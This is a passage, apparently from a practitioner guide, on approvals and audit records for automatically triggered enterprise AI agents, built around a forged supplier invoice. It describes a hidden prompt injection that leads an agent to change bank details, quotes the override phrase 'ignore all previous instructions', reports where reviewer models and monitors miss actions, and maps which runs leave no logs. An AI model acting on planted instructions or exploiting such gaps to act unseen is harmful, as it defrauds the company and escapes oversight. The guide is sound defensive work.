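Glean advises flagging matches for 7 to 14 days before filtering or blocking them, which is a sound way to find out how often a rule will interrupt people. At 2,000 runs a day, a two-week trial would produce about 1,400 false alarms, which is plenty for fixing a badly written condition. The accounts-payable department, with 40 runs a day, would get about 28. It would probably see no real violations, so it would learn almost nothing about what the rule catches. Even at 2,000 runs a day, a trial can't show how many violations the rule misses.

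Two weeks can also miss the month-end rush, when invoices and amounts look different. A weekly agent runs only once or twice in two weeks, so for such agents the company should count runs instead of days.

Flagging also tests only the check. Flagged calls still go through, so the trial doesn't show whether an agent would retry, give up or produce a misleading report after a refusal. After the trial, the company could turn on blocking for one low-risk agent and read its output for a few nights before extending blocking to others.

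Meanwhile, the rule does not protect the company. In the larger example, 28 violations would go through in two weeks, although the rule would flag about 25 of them. Letting violations through is a poor choice when the actions are irreversible, so the department could block changes to bank details in triggered runs from the first day.

Glean's guide recommends rolling out its content policies in four phases: turn on the checks for test users, flag matches for all users, block high-confidence matches in selected policies, and keep monitoring. The guide defines the early phases by which users they cover and doesn't specify when to include automatically triggered agents.

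Trying the policy in chat first, as Glean also suggests, could make it look better than it is. At the same false-alarm rate, 2,000 chat messages a day produce 10 false alarms, each of which requires someone to reword a question. The 2,000 triggered runs produce 100, with no user present to reword the request.

The rate will probably differ too. Glean says its prompt-injection policy doesn't flag harmless prompts such as a question about the capital of France or a request for help with a birthday party. But invoice emails are full of instructions to the reader, and "please disregard our previous invoice" looks a little like "ignore all previous instructions". Two weeks with few matches in chat don't show how the policy will treat that sentence, so the company can find out only by running the policy in flag mode on the triggered runs.

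## Arranging human approval when nobody is watching

An approval prompt works only if somebody answers it. When a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent at 10 a.m. to email a new supplier, the product can show what the agent plans to do and wait a few seconds for a click. If the agent runs at 2 a.m., when nobody is there to click, the run has to wait, fail, send the question to someone who will see it later, or go ahead without approval. Different products do each of these, and vendors are often vague about which.

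### What happens to an unanswered prompt

According to Microsoft, a Copilot Studio run can fail if the agent asks for a login or a missing detail and nobody answers. A clerk who answers at 8:00 is too late, and somebody has to start the run again. An agent built to ask "Shall I send this?" would probably have the same problem.

ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents capabilities* explains that a non-interactive agent never asks the user for missing information. Instead, the software changes the model's instructions so that the model can proceed without it. That may be fine for a missing order number, but not for a missing approval. For approvals, builders can set individual tools to *supervised mode*, which requires a person's consent before the tool acts. ServiceNow doesn't explain who gives that consent when an automatic trigger starts the run.

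Administrators can require approval before a Workspace Studio flow shares data outside the company, runs a custom step or uses a third-party connector, according to Google's *Manage collaboration steps and approvals for Studio flows*. Quinney says the flow's owner must approve external sharing, and that requests appear on an approvals page in Studio. Administrators can also write data loss prevention rules that require confirmation only in certain cases.

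Google's arrangement sends the decision to a person, but usually to the one who built the flow. The accounts payable manager would be approving the work of their own agent, although companies normally want a second person involved in payments. Requests may also sit unread while the manager is on vacation.

Crisp, a retail data company, lets its scheduled agents keep working when one action needs approval, such as an email to someone who isn't on the approved list. The software sets aside that action and finishes everything else. The report lists what is missing, and the user gets an email with a link to an approvals inbox. With this approach, one email awaiting approval in the nightly invoice run wouldn't hold up the other 39 invoices.

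As of April 2026, Glean agents ask for confirmation of write actions only in interactive sessions in Glean's web app, according to *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*. In those sessions, an agent pauses before each write action and shows the target app, the record if known, and a short description of the change. In scheduled and background runs, agents can perform only a small set of write actions, and they do so without confirmation.

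Glean also mentions an Agent Inbox that can notify users when a background run is waiting for approval, but it doesn't explain which actions in these runs would need approval if eligible actions skip it.

Even a user who is present may not get a useful prompt. Glean's confirmations don't extend to Slack or Microsoft Teams. Its web app has no editable preview for Google and Microsoft actions that create emails, so clicking "Allow" runs the action directly. A clerk could approve an email after reading only a short description of it.

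### OpenAI's "Always ask" on a schedule

In OpenAI's workspace agents, write actions default to "Always ask". Depending on the app, builders can change this to "Never ask" or choose a setting for each action. OpenAI suggests requiring permission for steps such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email.

OpenAI's instructions for workspace agents don't specify what a scheduled run does when it reaches "Always ask". Three related documents suggest that it stops and waits:

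- OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* covers a separate feature. If an action in such a task requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it.
- When a company's own software starts a workspace agent, it can check on the run's progress. The status "suspended" means that the agent is waiting for an external action or tool, which might include an approval.
- OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) tells developers what to check if a run starts but produces no output. One possible cause is a write action that still needs approval.

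None of these gives a time limit or confirms the behavior for a scheduled workspace agent. An administrator can find out by scheduling a harmless write action, such as adding a row to a test spreadsheet, and leaving the prompt unanswered overnight.

The test should include a second run, because one invoice that needs approval at 23:10 might keep the agent from handling any later invoice. OpenAI says that in the separate scheduled-tasks feature, the *task* pauses while it waits for approval, and it tells users whose event-triggered task has stopped responding to look for a pending approval.

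OpenAI describes the approval setting as part of the agent's app connections and lists no separate setting for schedules. If a builder chooses "Never ask" so that the nightly run doesn't stop for approval, the change would probably also remove the prompt when a clerk starts the agent during the day. The builder could instead duplicate the agent, keep "Always ask" on the clerks' copy and give the scheduled copy fewer tools. OpenAI recommends automatic approval only for low-risk writes.

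### Choosing a mode for each trigger

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product for finding and fixing faults in cloud systems. As of March 2026, teams chose its approval mode separately for each trigger and scheduled task. In review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting a slow web service, and waits for someone to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards.

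By default, incident response plans are set to review mode and scheduled tasks to autonomous mode. A global setting limits both, and its default allows only review. A new scheduled task presumably stays in review until an administrator raises the limit, and then might start acting on its own even though nobody has edited the task.

Microsoft's instructions are inconsistent here. Microsoft says most teams leave the global limit at review and switch selected triggers to autonomous, which the limit shouldn't allow.

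Autonomous runs can also get stuck when the agent lacks permission for an action, even a read-only one. The agent then asks for temporary access on a user's behalf.

Microsoft recommends review mode for security alerts and for faults in live systems, and autonomous mode for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. It advises teams to start in review mode, observe the agent for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the triggers where they consistently approve the agent's proposals.

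The number of proposals matters more than the number of weeks. An agent that makes one proposal a night makes 28 in four weeks. Even if all 28 were correct, its true error rate could be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. An agent that drafts forty payments a night makes 1,120 proposals in that time, and a perfect record would put the upper limit on its error rate below 0.3% if errors are independent. Suppliers change banks so rarely that accounts payable might see two or three such proposals a month, far too few to justify letting the agent handle them alone.

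Microsoft's advice also assumes that people read what they approve.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

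The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding a tester's approval to auto mode would have made almost no difference. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The study probably understates how well an accounts-payable clerk would handle a single important request. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, and they were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode when it published the results. But the study is strong evidence against the common design in which an agent asks for approval of everything and the company counts each click as oversight.

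Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rate suggests that people read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they watch for problems instead of approving each step. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent during the workday, but it doesn't work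 for one that runs overnight when nobody is watching.

Data from the same study suggest that a company could ask for far fewer approvals. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If forty invoices need ten tool calls each, about three of the four hundred calls each night would be irreversible at that rate. The accounts-payable agent will have more because it sends email, and the rate itself is uncertain because Claude classified the calls without seeing the customers' full systems. Still, a person could realistically review three calls carefully in the morning, but not four hundred.

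### Replacing the approver with software

Auto mode's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to approve an action it should block. It also removes tool results, because outsiders can plant instructions in them.

In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless calls.

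In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the risky action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement on having no checks, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

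If the reviewer has trouble judging consent when a user is typing, it will have more trouble when no user is present. Glean's alignment check, which covers write actions that run without confirmation, has the same problem. Glean says the check can detect three kinds of error: the wrong tool, the right tool with wrong or malicious inputs, and an action that departs from the user's request or the agent's instructions.

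Glean doesn't explain what replaces the user's request in an automatically triggered run. There are three candidates, and they give different results for the forged Hartley invoice:

- **The saved instructions.** If the manager wrote "match new invoices to purchase orders", a change of bank details would stand out. This works for the 2:00 schedule, but an email trigger may have no such text.
- **The trigger payload.** The attacker wrote the email, so the check would compare the attacker's request with an action that carries it out, and find that they agree.
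- **The agent's general instructions.** If these tell the agent to keep supplier records up to date, a new account number fits them.

Anthropic encountered a version of the payload problem when one Claude agent handed work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, when the reviewer can still compare it with what the person asked for. When an email triggers an agent, there is no employee request for the reviewer to compare the task with.

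Anthropic also tried a reviewer that saw only tool calls and no user messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly requested. Checking unattended runs may involve the same tradeoff between assuming consent that nobody gave and raising more false alarms.

The department can make the comparison easier by writing narrower instructions. "Keep supplier records up to date" permits almost any change to a record, whereas acting on the forged invoice would clearly violate "Never change bank details, phone numbers or email addresses". The alignment check would still only flag the change, so the department needs something else to stop it.

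### When European law requires a person

Two European Union laws give people a role in some automated decisions. Neither requires someone to approve every action an agent takes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This can happen after the decision is made, so an approval prompt isn't the only way to comply.

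Merely having someone click "Approve" doesn't exempt a company from Article 22 of the GDPR. On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

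By this reasoning, an agent that scores job applicants overnight could be making the decisions if recruiters almost always follow its scores. A log showing a 97% approval rate could be used as evidence against the company.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, managing employees and judging individuals' creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

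These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for those uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act's bans on certain practices, such as manipulative AI that causes significant harm, have applied since February 2025, and Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

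| Agent | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants overnight | Yes, if the ranking in effect decides who is rejected | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Refuses consumers' loan applications | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Assigns shifts based on employees' past behavior | Perhaps, if it greatly affects their pay or hours | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Holds a self-employed supplier's invoice as suspected fraud | Perhaps, if the delay seriously harms the supplier | No |
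| Matches companies' invoices to purchase orders | No | No |
| Restarts a slow web service | No | No, unless it is a safety component of critical infrastructure |

Each row stays the same no matter what starts the run. The recruitment agent could rank applicants at 2:00 with nobody watching, as long as a recruiter can properly review the ranking in the morning. If it also emails the rejections at 2:00, the recruiter's review comes too late to stop them.

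A company that builds such an agent with a general tool may also take on the developer's duties. Under Article 25, this happens when a company changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by turning a general office agent into one that screens job applicants.

Neither law covers most of the accounts-payable agent's work, because most of the suppliers it pays are companies and paying invoices isn't a high-risk use. The department still needs approvals, to guard against fraud and expensive mistakes.

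### An approval plan for the accounts-payable agent

If the department required approval for every write action, 40 invoices could produce 40 draft payments and 40 confirmation emails, so a clerk would face 80 prompts each morning. Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in twenty after far fewer prompts. The following plan requires approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

| Action in an unattended run | What happens | Who answers | If nobody answers |
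|---|---|---|---|
| Search orders and match invoices | Runs alone | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Draft a payment to the account on file | Runs alone | A clerk releases the payment later | The draft stays unpaid, and the manager gets a reminder before the due date |
| Send a standard confirmation to an address on file | Runs alone, up to 50 a night | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Send any other email | Waits, while the rest of the run continues | The clerk on duty | The request expires after one working day, and the email stays unsent |
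| Change a supplier's phone number or email address | Waits | A clerk who checks with the supplier | The old details stay |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The agent can only submit a request | A clerk calls the supplier, then the manager approves | The old account stays |

Phone numbers are on the list because the clerk uses them to confirm new bank accounts. An attacker who first gets the agent to change Hartley's phone number will answer the clerk's call. For the same reason, the clerk has to call the number that was on file before the invoice arrived.

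An unanswered request always counts as refused. For a change of bank details, the company keeps paying the old account. If Hartley really has closed that account, the bank will probably return the money and Hartley will be paid late, which is annoying but much better than paying a thief. The plan doesn't suspend payments while a request is open, because anyone could then delay Hartley's money by sending a forged request to change the account.

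The clerk on duty checks the queue at 8:30. At 11:00, unanswered requests also go to a deputy. Neither can approve a request they caused, for example by adding a job to the department's shared list. The manager built the agent, so the manager's approval of a bank change counts only after a clerk has made the call.

Each request should show the old and new values side by side, with the original email and its sender's full address. The software should take these from the supplier database and the mailbox. If it shows only the agent's summary, a hijacked agent can describe the change as fixing a typo. An approval should cover exactly the values on the screen. If the record changes between 2:00 and 8:30, the clerk has to decide again.

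If a clerk starts the agent at 10:00, the clerk can approve an unusual email on the spot, but a change to bank details still needs the call and the manager. If the clerk starts a long reconciliation at 17:30 and goes home, any prompt left unanswered for 15 minutes moves to the morning queue, and the agent continues with the other invoices.

Not every product can do this. If the department's product pauses the whole run at the first approval request, the builder should remove the unattended agent's tools that need approval and have the agent list those actions in its morning report, so that a clerk can carry them out by hand.

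Once a month, the manager can add a harmless fake request to the queue, such as a bank change for an invented supplier, and see whether anyone approves it without calling to check. If someone does, the department should cut the number of requests before it adds another approval step. The manager should also review expired requests every week. If requests from a supplier's emails expire three times in a row, the supplier may be an attacker, or may be waiting for an answer that no one has had time to approve.

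## Checking what records each kind of run leaves

An unattended run leaves only what the software recorded, whereas a person who took part in a chat may also remember what happened. If an agent asks for approval overnight, a clerk sees the request in the morning. But if it changes a supplier's account number at 23:10 without asking, the company can learn of the change only from its records or from the supplier.

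### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct a run

Suppose Hartley calls in two weeks' time to ask about an unpaid invoice, and the account number on file turns out to belong to someone else. To find out how it got there, a reviewer needs six things:

| Part of the record | Contents for the 23:10 run | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What started the run | The email trigger, the time and the email's ID | The run looks like one that a clerk started |
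| Trigger payload | The email and the PDF as the agent received them, including the white text | The reviewer finds the change but not the instruction behind it |
| Identity | The manager's login, and the fact that an agent was using it | The manager appears to have made the change |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | The old and new account numbers, the supplier lookup, the email to an outsider | The reviewer knows that the agent updated a record but not how |
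| Approvals | Who approved which values, or that the agent asked nobody | An automatic approval looks like a person's decision |
| Policy matches | The ban on emailing strangers matched, and the prompt-injection policy didn't apply | A run that no policy checked looks like a run that passed |

The last row is the hardest to fill because products usually record only matches. The company can work around this by saving a dated copy of each policy's scope whenever someone changes it. It should do the same with the agent's instructions, since the manager may have rewritten them by the time Hartley calls.

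The supplier database has its own log, which should show the new account number under the manager's login. That log is valuable because it doesn't depend on the agent's vendor, but it doesn't record why the agent made the change.

### How Claude Cowork got its records

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It reads and changes files, uses connected services and can run tasks on a schedule. In its first months, companies could get very few records from it.

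Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, in a copy from March 27, 2026, warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API (which lets a company's software retrieve records) or data exports. Cowork kept conversation histories on users' computers, where administrators could not export them. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails for compliance not to use Cowork for regulated work. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* cited this gap as the most critical reason for not yet enabling the product.

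Companies could already receive a stream of Cowork events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending activity data to monitoring software. Anthropic expanded the stream when Cowork became generally available, shortly before mid-April. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the stream then included tool calls, files that Cowork read or changed, and whether a person had approved each action. This helped security teams watch for unusual activity, but Anthropic still says the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

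Anthropic later made the full text of sessions available. On August 11, its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that let Enterprise customers retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity in one transcript. The feature became generally available on August 26, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Harmonic Security.

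The audit log still seems not to cover Cowork or scheduled tasks. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists events for sign-ins, projects, files and chats, but none for either of these. Its newest entry dates from July 2025, so the list could be out of date. Harmonic Security, whose guide is current as of September 14, also found no Cowork events in the export. A reviewer who finds no entry at 2:00 in the audit log therefore can't tell whether the 2:00 run took place or what it did.

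While the Compliance API is off, Anthropic doesn't record the activity feed, which lists events such as sign-ins and file uploads, or the transcripts of sessions on employees' computers. Companies that turn the API on late, or switch it off, can't recover these records for the time it was off. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the feed does record the API being switched off, so a reviewer can see who did it and when.

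### What the event stream omits for scheduled tasks

By default, current versions of Cowork send only metadata to the event stream. To add the text of prompts, responses and tool inputs, a company installs a policy called `otlpContentCapture` on employees' computers. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains which runs the policy affects:

| Cowork run | Text of prompts and tool inputs |
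|---|---|
| Started from the desktop app, whether it runs on the computer or in the cloud | Included if the device policy turns it on |
| Started on the web or in the mobile app | Not included |
| Scheduled task in the cloud | Not included |

The likely reason, as with data loss prevention on the clerks' computers, is that no device is involved when the cloud starts a task at 2:00.

Metadata shows that a tool ran, whether it succeeded and how long it took. It doesn't include the recipient of an email or the new value in a supplier record. For connected services, even the server and tool names depend on content capture, according to Anthropic. The security team might therefore see that a tool call succeeded at 2:04 but be unable to tell whether it looked something up or changed bank details.

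This matters most for alerts. A security team might write an alert for emails to addresses outside the company and test it by asking Cowork on a laptop to send such an email. The alert will work in that test, but it can't work for a scheduled task in the cloud, because that task's events don't include the address.

The stream can also miss every scheduled task that runs in the cloud. Laptop sessions send events over the laptop's own connection, so the events can reach a collector (the server that receives them) inside the company network. Events from cloud sessions come from Anthropic's servers. For those sessions, Anthropic requires the collector to have an `https://` address whose hostname resolves only to public IP addresses, among other conditions, and recommends port 443. If the address doesn't qualify, the settings page still accepts it and laptop events still arrive, but cloud sessions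 send nothing. The security team would see plenty of daytime activity from laptops and might conclude that little ran at night.

The stream's records of approvals are more useful. Events show whether a user approved or rejected an action, or existing permissions allowed it. In Cowork's automatic mode, an event can also show whether the reviewing model allowed the call, blocked it, gave no usable verdict or was unavailable. Cowork also refuses the call in the last two cases. Administrators can use these recorded outcomes to separate false alarms from outages, which otherwise look alike in a list of refused actions.

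A company on Anthropic's Team plan can receive the event stream but can't retrieve transcripts, which require the Enterprise plan. For scheduled tasks in the cloud, Anthropic's monitoring then provides metadata at most, so the company would have to rely on the logs of the systems those tasks change.

### What the transcripts cover for scheduled tasks

On the Enterprise plan, each cloud run of a Cowork scheduled task has its own transcript, which contains the prompts, Claude's responses, and the tool calls and their results. A reviewer who finds the right transcript will have most of the information missing from the event stream.

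Filtering cloud sessions by the manager's name returns what the manager did by day but none of the nightly runs. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that an agent owns the runs of a scheduled task, and filtering by user excludes every session that an agent owns. A reviewer who suspects that something happened under the manager's name therefore has to list all sessions for the period and check a separate field, `started_by_user`, for the person behind each run.

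Matching a run to its task was harder still, because the record had no field for the task's name or schedule. Anthropic's *원격 세션 목록 조회*, the Korean edition of the reference page for listing cloud sessions, now includes a `scheduled_task_id` field, which lets a reviewer group the runs of one task. The field can be empty even when a task started the session, and the task may no longer exist. The page's sample record has both a task ID and a user as owner, so searching only for sessions owned by agents can miss scheduled runs.

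The Compliance API also can't list a company's scheduled tasks. An administrator can use it to get evidence about runs that took place, but not to check whether a scheduled run failed to start.

The transcripts themselves leave some things out, and several of these matter for a forged invoice:

- **PDFs and images.** A cloud transcript contains text only. If the agent opened the Hartley PDF directly, the hidden instruction may be missing from the transcript. If a tool first extracted the text, the instruction should appear in the tool's result. The company should keep the original email either way.
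- **Long tool results.** By default, the API cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a result after 10,000 bytes. A list of 2,000 suppliers at 60 bytes each comes to 120,000 bytes, so the reviewer would see the first twelfth of what the agent read. The reviewer can request up to about a megabyte.
- **Claude's reasoning.** Transcripts omit the text in which the model works out what to do, so a reviewer has to infer from the sequence of calls why the agent changed the record.
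- **Deleted sessions.** When a user deletes a cloud session, the API stops returning it and the company can't recover it. Anthropic sets no default limit on how long it keeps these transcripts, but that doesn't protect them from a user.

Regular exports to the company's own archive solve the last problem. The archive needs tighter access rules than an ordinary activity log, because transcripts can contain account numbers, personal data and passwords that passed through a tool.

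The reviewer also shouldn't assume that the user named in an activity feed entry took the action. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that the entry may come from a process that Anthropic ran on the user's behalf. An entry for viewing a chat means that an app loaded the chat, perhaps in the background. When a retention rule deletes a chat, the feed doesn't record the deletion, so a missing deletion entry doesn't prove that the chat still exists.

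Claude Code, the coding agent, has a larger gap. Its *routines* are saved jobs that run in the cloud. Anthropic says that they can run shell commands and never ask for approval, and that the Compliance API doesn't return their transcripts. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists a feed event type for the creation of a Claude Code session, but that would show at most that a routine had started.

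A developer can create this gap by clicking "New remote task" in the desktop app, which creates a cloud routine. "New local task" creates a scheduled task that runs on the developer's machine, where Anthropic captures Claude Code sessions. But the record of a local session contains the user and the times and has no field for a schedule, so a scheduled job would probably look like the developer's own work.

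### Claude Tag and the missing log of who asked

Claude Tag, Anthropic's beta product for Slack, shares credentials across a channel, which makes it harder to trace an action to a person. Its admin page lists the scheduled work in every channel and the member who created each routine, which is a better starting point for an inventory than Cowork offers. Anyone in a channel can also ask Claude to list the jobs there or disable one. This is convenient when a job malfunctions, but it also means any clerk in the channel could stop the nightly invoice run.

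Anthropic states plainly that Claude Tag has no log of every task and who asked for it. A reviewer has to start from the action and work backwards:

1. The supplier database shows that Claude's service account changed Hartley's number at 23:10.
2. The reviewer looks for a Slack thread in which Claude was working at that time. For code changes, the change itself links to the thread.
3. On the Enterprise plan, the reviewer reads the session's transcript, which includes the tool calls.
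4. The session record may identify the person who started the run, but this field can be empty. Individual messages can also carry the ID of their sender, when Claude Tag can determine it.

This works well enough for one suspicious change, but it would be slow for a broader question, such as which clerks have asked Claude to edit supplier records this month.

Claude Tag also offers an export of its network requests. Anthropic calls the export best effort and warns that a request can go through without an entry. An older copy of Anthropic's instructions described an hourly file that left out traffic to code repositories and MCP tools. The export can therefore provide evidence that an agent contacted an attacker's server, but it can't rule that out. For connected services, Anthropic recommends also checking the service's own audit log.

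In mid-September, Harmonic Security still told customers that the Compliance API didn't cover Claude Tag. Anthropic's main page on transcripts now includes Claude Tag, but its FAQ still describes the API as returning only Cowork sessions. Transcripts disappear when someone removes the channel from Claude Tag, deletes the channel in Slack or disconnects the workspace. A company should therefore export the transcripts before shutting down a channel after an incident.

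### Purview's records assume a user

Microsoft organizes its compliance records around people. In Purview, it defines the usage event for its AI products as a user's interaction, lists a licensed user as a prerequisite, and stores the text of prompts and responses in that user's mailbox. This suits chat, because a compliance officer can search a clerk's mailbox for a Copilot conversation about Hartley, and the company can apply its existing rules for keeping employees' messages.

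Microsoft takes the same approach in its guidance for Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent separate from Anthropic's Claude Cowork. It says the audit log captures how and when users interact with the app and can include references to the files involved and their sensitivity labels. Microsoft's first example of a typical event is a user starting a new conversation.

None of this explains what happens when an invoice email starts a Copilot Studio agent and no user takes part. Microsoft's descriptions of the event, the license and the mailbox don't address that case, and there are at least three possibilities:

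- The record goes under the manager, whose credentials the agent uses. A search of the manager's messages would then mix the manager's words with the agent's, and the record might disappear with the mailbox when the manager leaves.
- The record goes under the agent's own account, if it has one. A search limited to employees would miss it.
- The run leaves no usage event in Purview, and an empty search result means nothing.

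An administrator can check whether Purview records a run triggered by email by sending the agent a made-up phrase, waiting a day and searching Purview for the phrase across all accounts. Even if the search finds nothing, Copilot Studio's Activity page should show the run with its trigger and steps. But the compliance officer who searches Purview may not know about that page or have access to it.

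### Trigger events at OpenAI and flow owners at Google

OpenAI's compliance logs for workspace agents include events for triggers and for connectors, the links between an agent and other apps. A reviewer can therefore tell whether a schedule or a clerk started a run and which systems the agent contacted. This covers the first row of the table of contents above, which many user-based logs lack. The company also needs the agent's configuration from the same date to judge whether the agent was supposed to contact those systems.

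In August 2026, Google let Workspace Studio flows send email on their own and added auditing for flows. The logs identify both the flow and its owner, even if colleagues see only one of the two names on an action. This helps investigators avoid the common mistake of thinking an employee sent an email that a flow sent. The company should also check whether its logs include the text the flow read before it acted, since a reviewer can't learn that from the names of the flow and its owner.

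### How much an agent does before the record arrives

OpenAI says its compliance logs usually arrive within 30 minutes. The number of actions an agent can complete in that time is the delay divided by the time per action. Assume one tool call every two seconds, with two write actions in every ten calls:

| Time until someone could see the record | Tool calls | Write actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 | 6 |
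| 30 minutes | 900 | 180 |
| 6½ hours, from 2:00 until the clerk checks at 8:30 | 11,700 | 2,340 |

The accounts-payable agent needs only 400 calls to process its forty invoices, which take 13 minutes and 20 seconds. The whole nightly run, including its 80 write actions, would be over before the first record arrived. An agent that needs ten seconds per call would have finished 18 of the forty invoices by then.

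The company's own software adds to the delay. If it collects new logs every 15 minutes, a record can take 45 minutes to trigger an alert, long enough for an agent to make 1,350 calls at the faster speed. Anthropic's activity feed is available within a minute but doesn't contain tool inputs. Transcripts of local sessions typically take a few minutes to appear.

Whether 30 minutes is too long depends on when the harm becomes permanent. If the agent changes Hartley's account number at 23:10 and the record arrives at 23:40, the company has more than six hours to correct it before payments go out at 6:00. If the agent emails the supplier list to an attacker, the attacker has it within seconds. Even an immediate log entry would come too late to prevent that, so the company needs a check before the tool call.

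Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, argues that a record no one reviews "isn't actually a control". It recommends sending the records to the system that already collects an organization's security logs and having a named person review them there.

Even if the accounts-payable department names someone to read logs on weekday mornings, that person will see a change made at 23:10 too late. The department could instead have software alert the person on call whenever a supplier's bank details change between 18:00 and 8:00. The alert should use the supplier database's log, which records the change regardless of what started the run or which product made it. Alerts for every write action would wake the person on call 80 times a night. Confirmation emails and draft payments can wait for the morning review, because a clerk still has to release the payments.

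### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Two articles of the AI Act deal with logs. Like Article 14, both cover only high-risk systems and apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must ensure this. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the customer monitor how the system operates. The article sets a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, where the log must include the start and end of each use.

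Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the company that uses the system in its work, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that the provider controls. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation, so storing the logs without reading them doesn't meet all of its duties.

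Invoice matching isn't a high-risk use, so neither article requires the accounts-payable department to keep anything. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. Suppose the personnel department has an agent do this overnight through Cowork on an employee's computer, and the company has set conversations to expire after 30 days, the shortest period Anthropic allows. If the company must keep those transcripts, Anthropic would delete them five months too early. Cloud transcripts have no such default limit, but a user could delete them. In both cases, the company should export the records, whether or not logs on a vendor's servers legally count as under its control.

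If the company has become the provider under Article 25 by repurposing a general agent, Article 12's logging requirement also applies to the product it chooses. A type of run with no retrievable transcript, such as a Claude Code routine, would be a poor basis for that system unless the company built its own logging.

### Records by product and kind of run

The table assumes that the company has turned on the relevant logging, and for Anthropic's products that it has the Enterprise plan.

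| Product | Chat | Interactive agent | Automatically triggered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude Cowork | Text of chats through the Compliance API | Transcripts. The event stream can include content for runs started from the desktop app | Transcripts of cloud runs, usually with a task ID but no task name or schedule. The event stream has metadata only |
| Claude Code | Not applicable | Transcripts of sessions on the user's machine, none of cloud sessions | No transcripts of cloud routines. Local scheduled runs probably look like the user's own |
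| Claude Tag | Not applicable | Slack thread, transcript and the connected service's log. The person who asked may be missing | The same, plus a list of scheduled work and who created it |
| Microsoft Purview | Usage events, with the text in the user's mailbox | The same, where Purview supports the agent | Unclear from Microsoft's documentation. Copilot Studio's Activity page shows triggers and steps |
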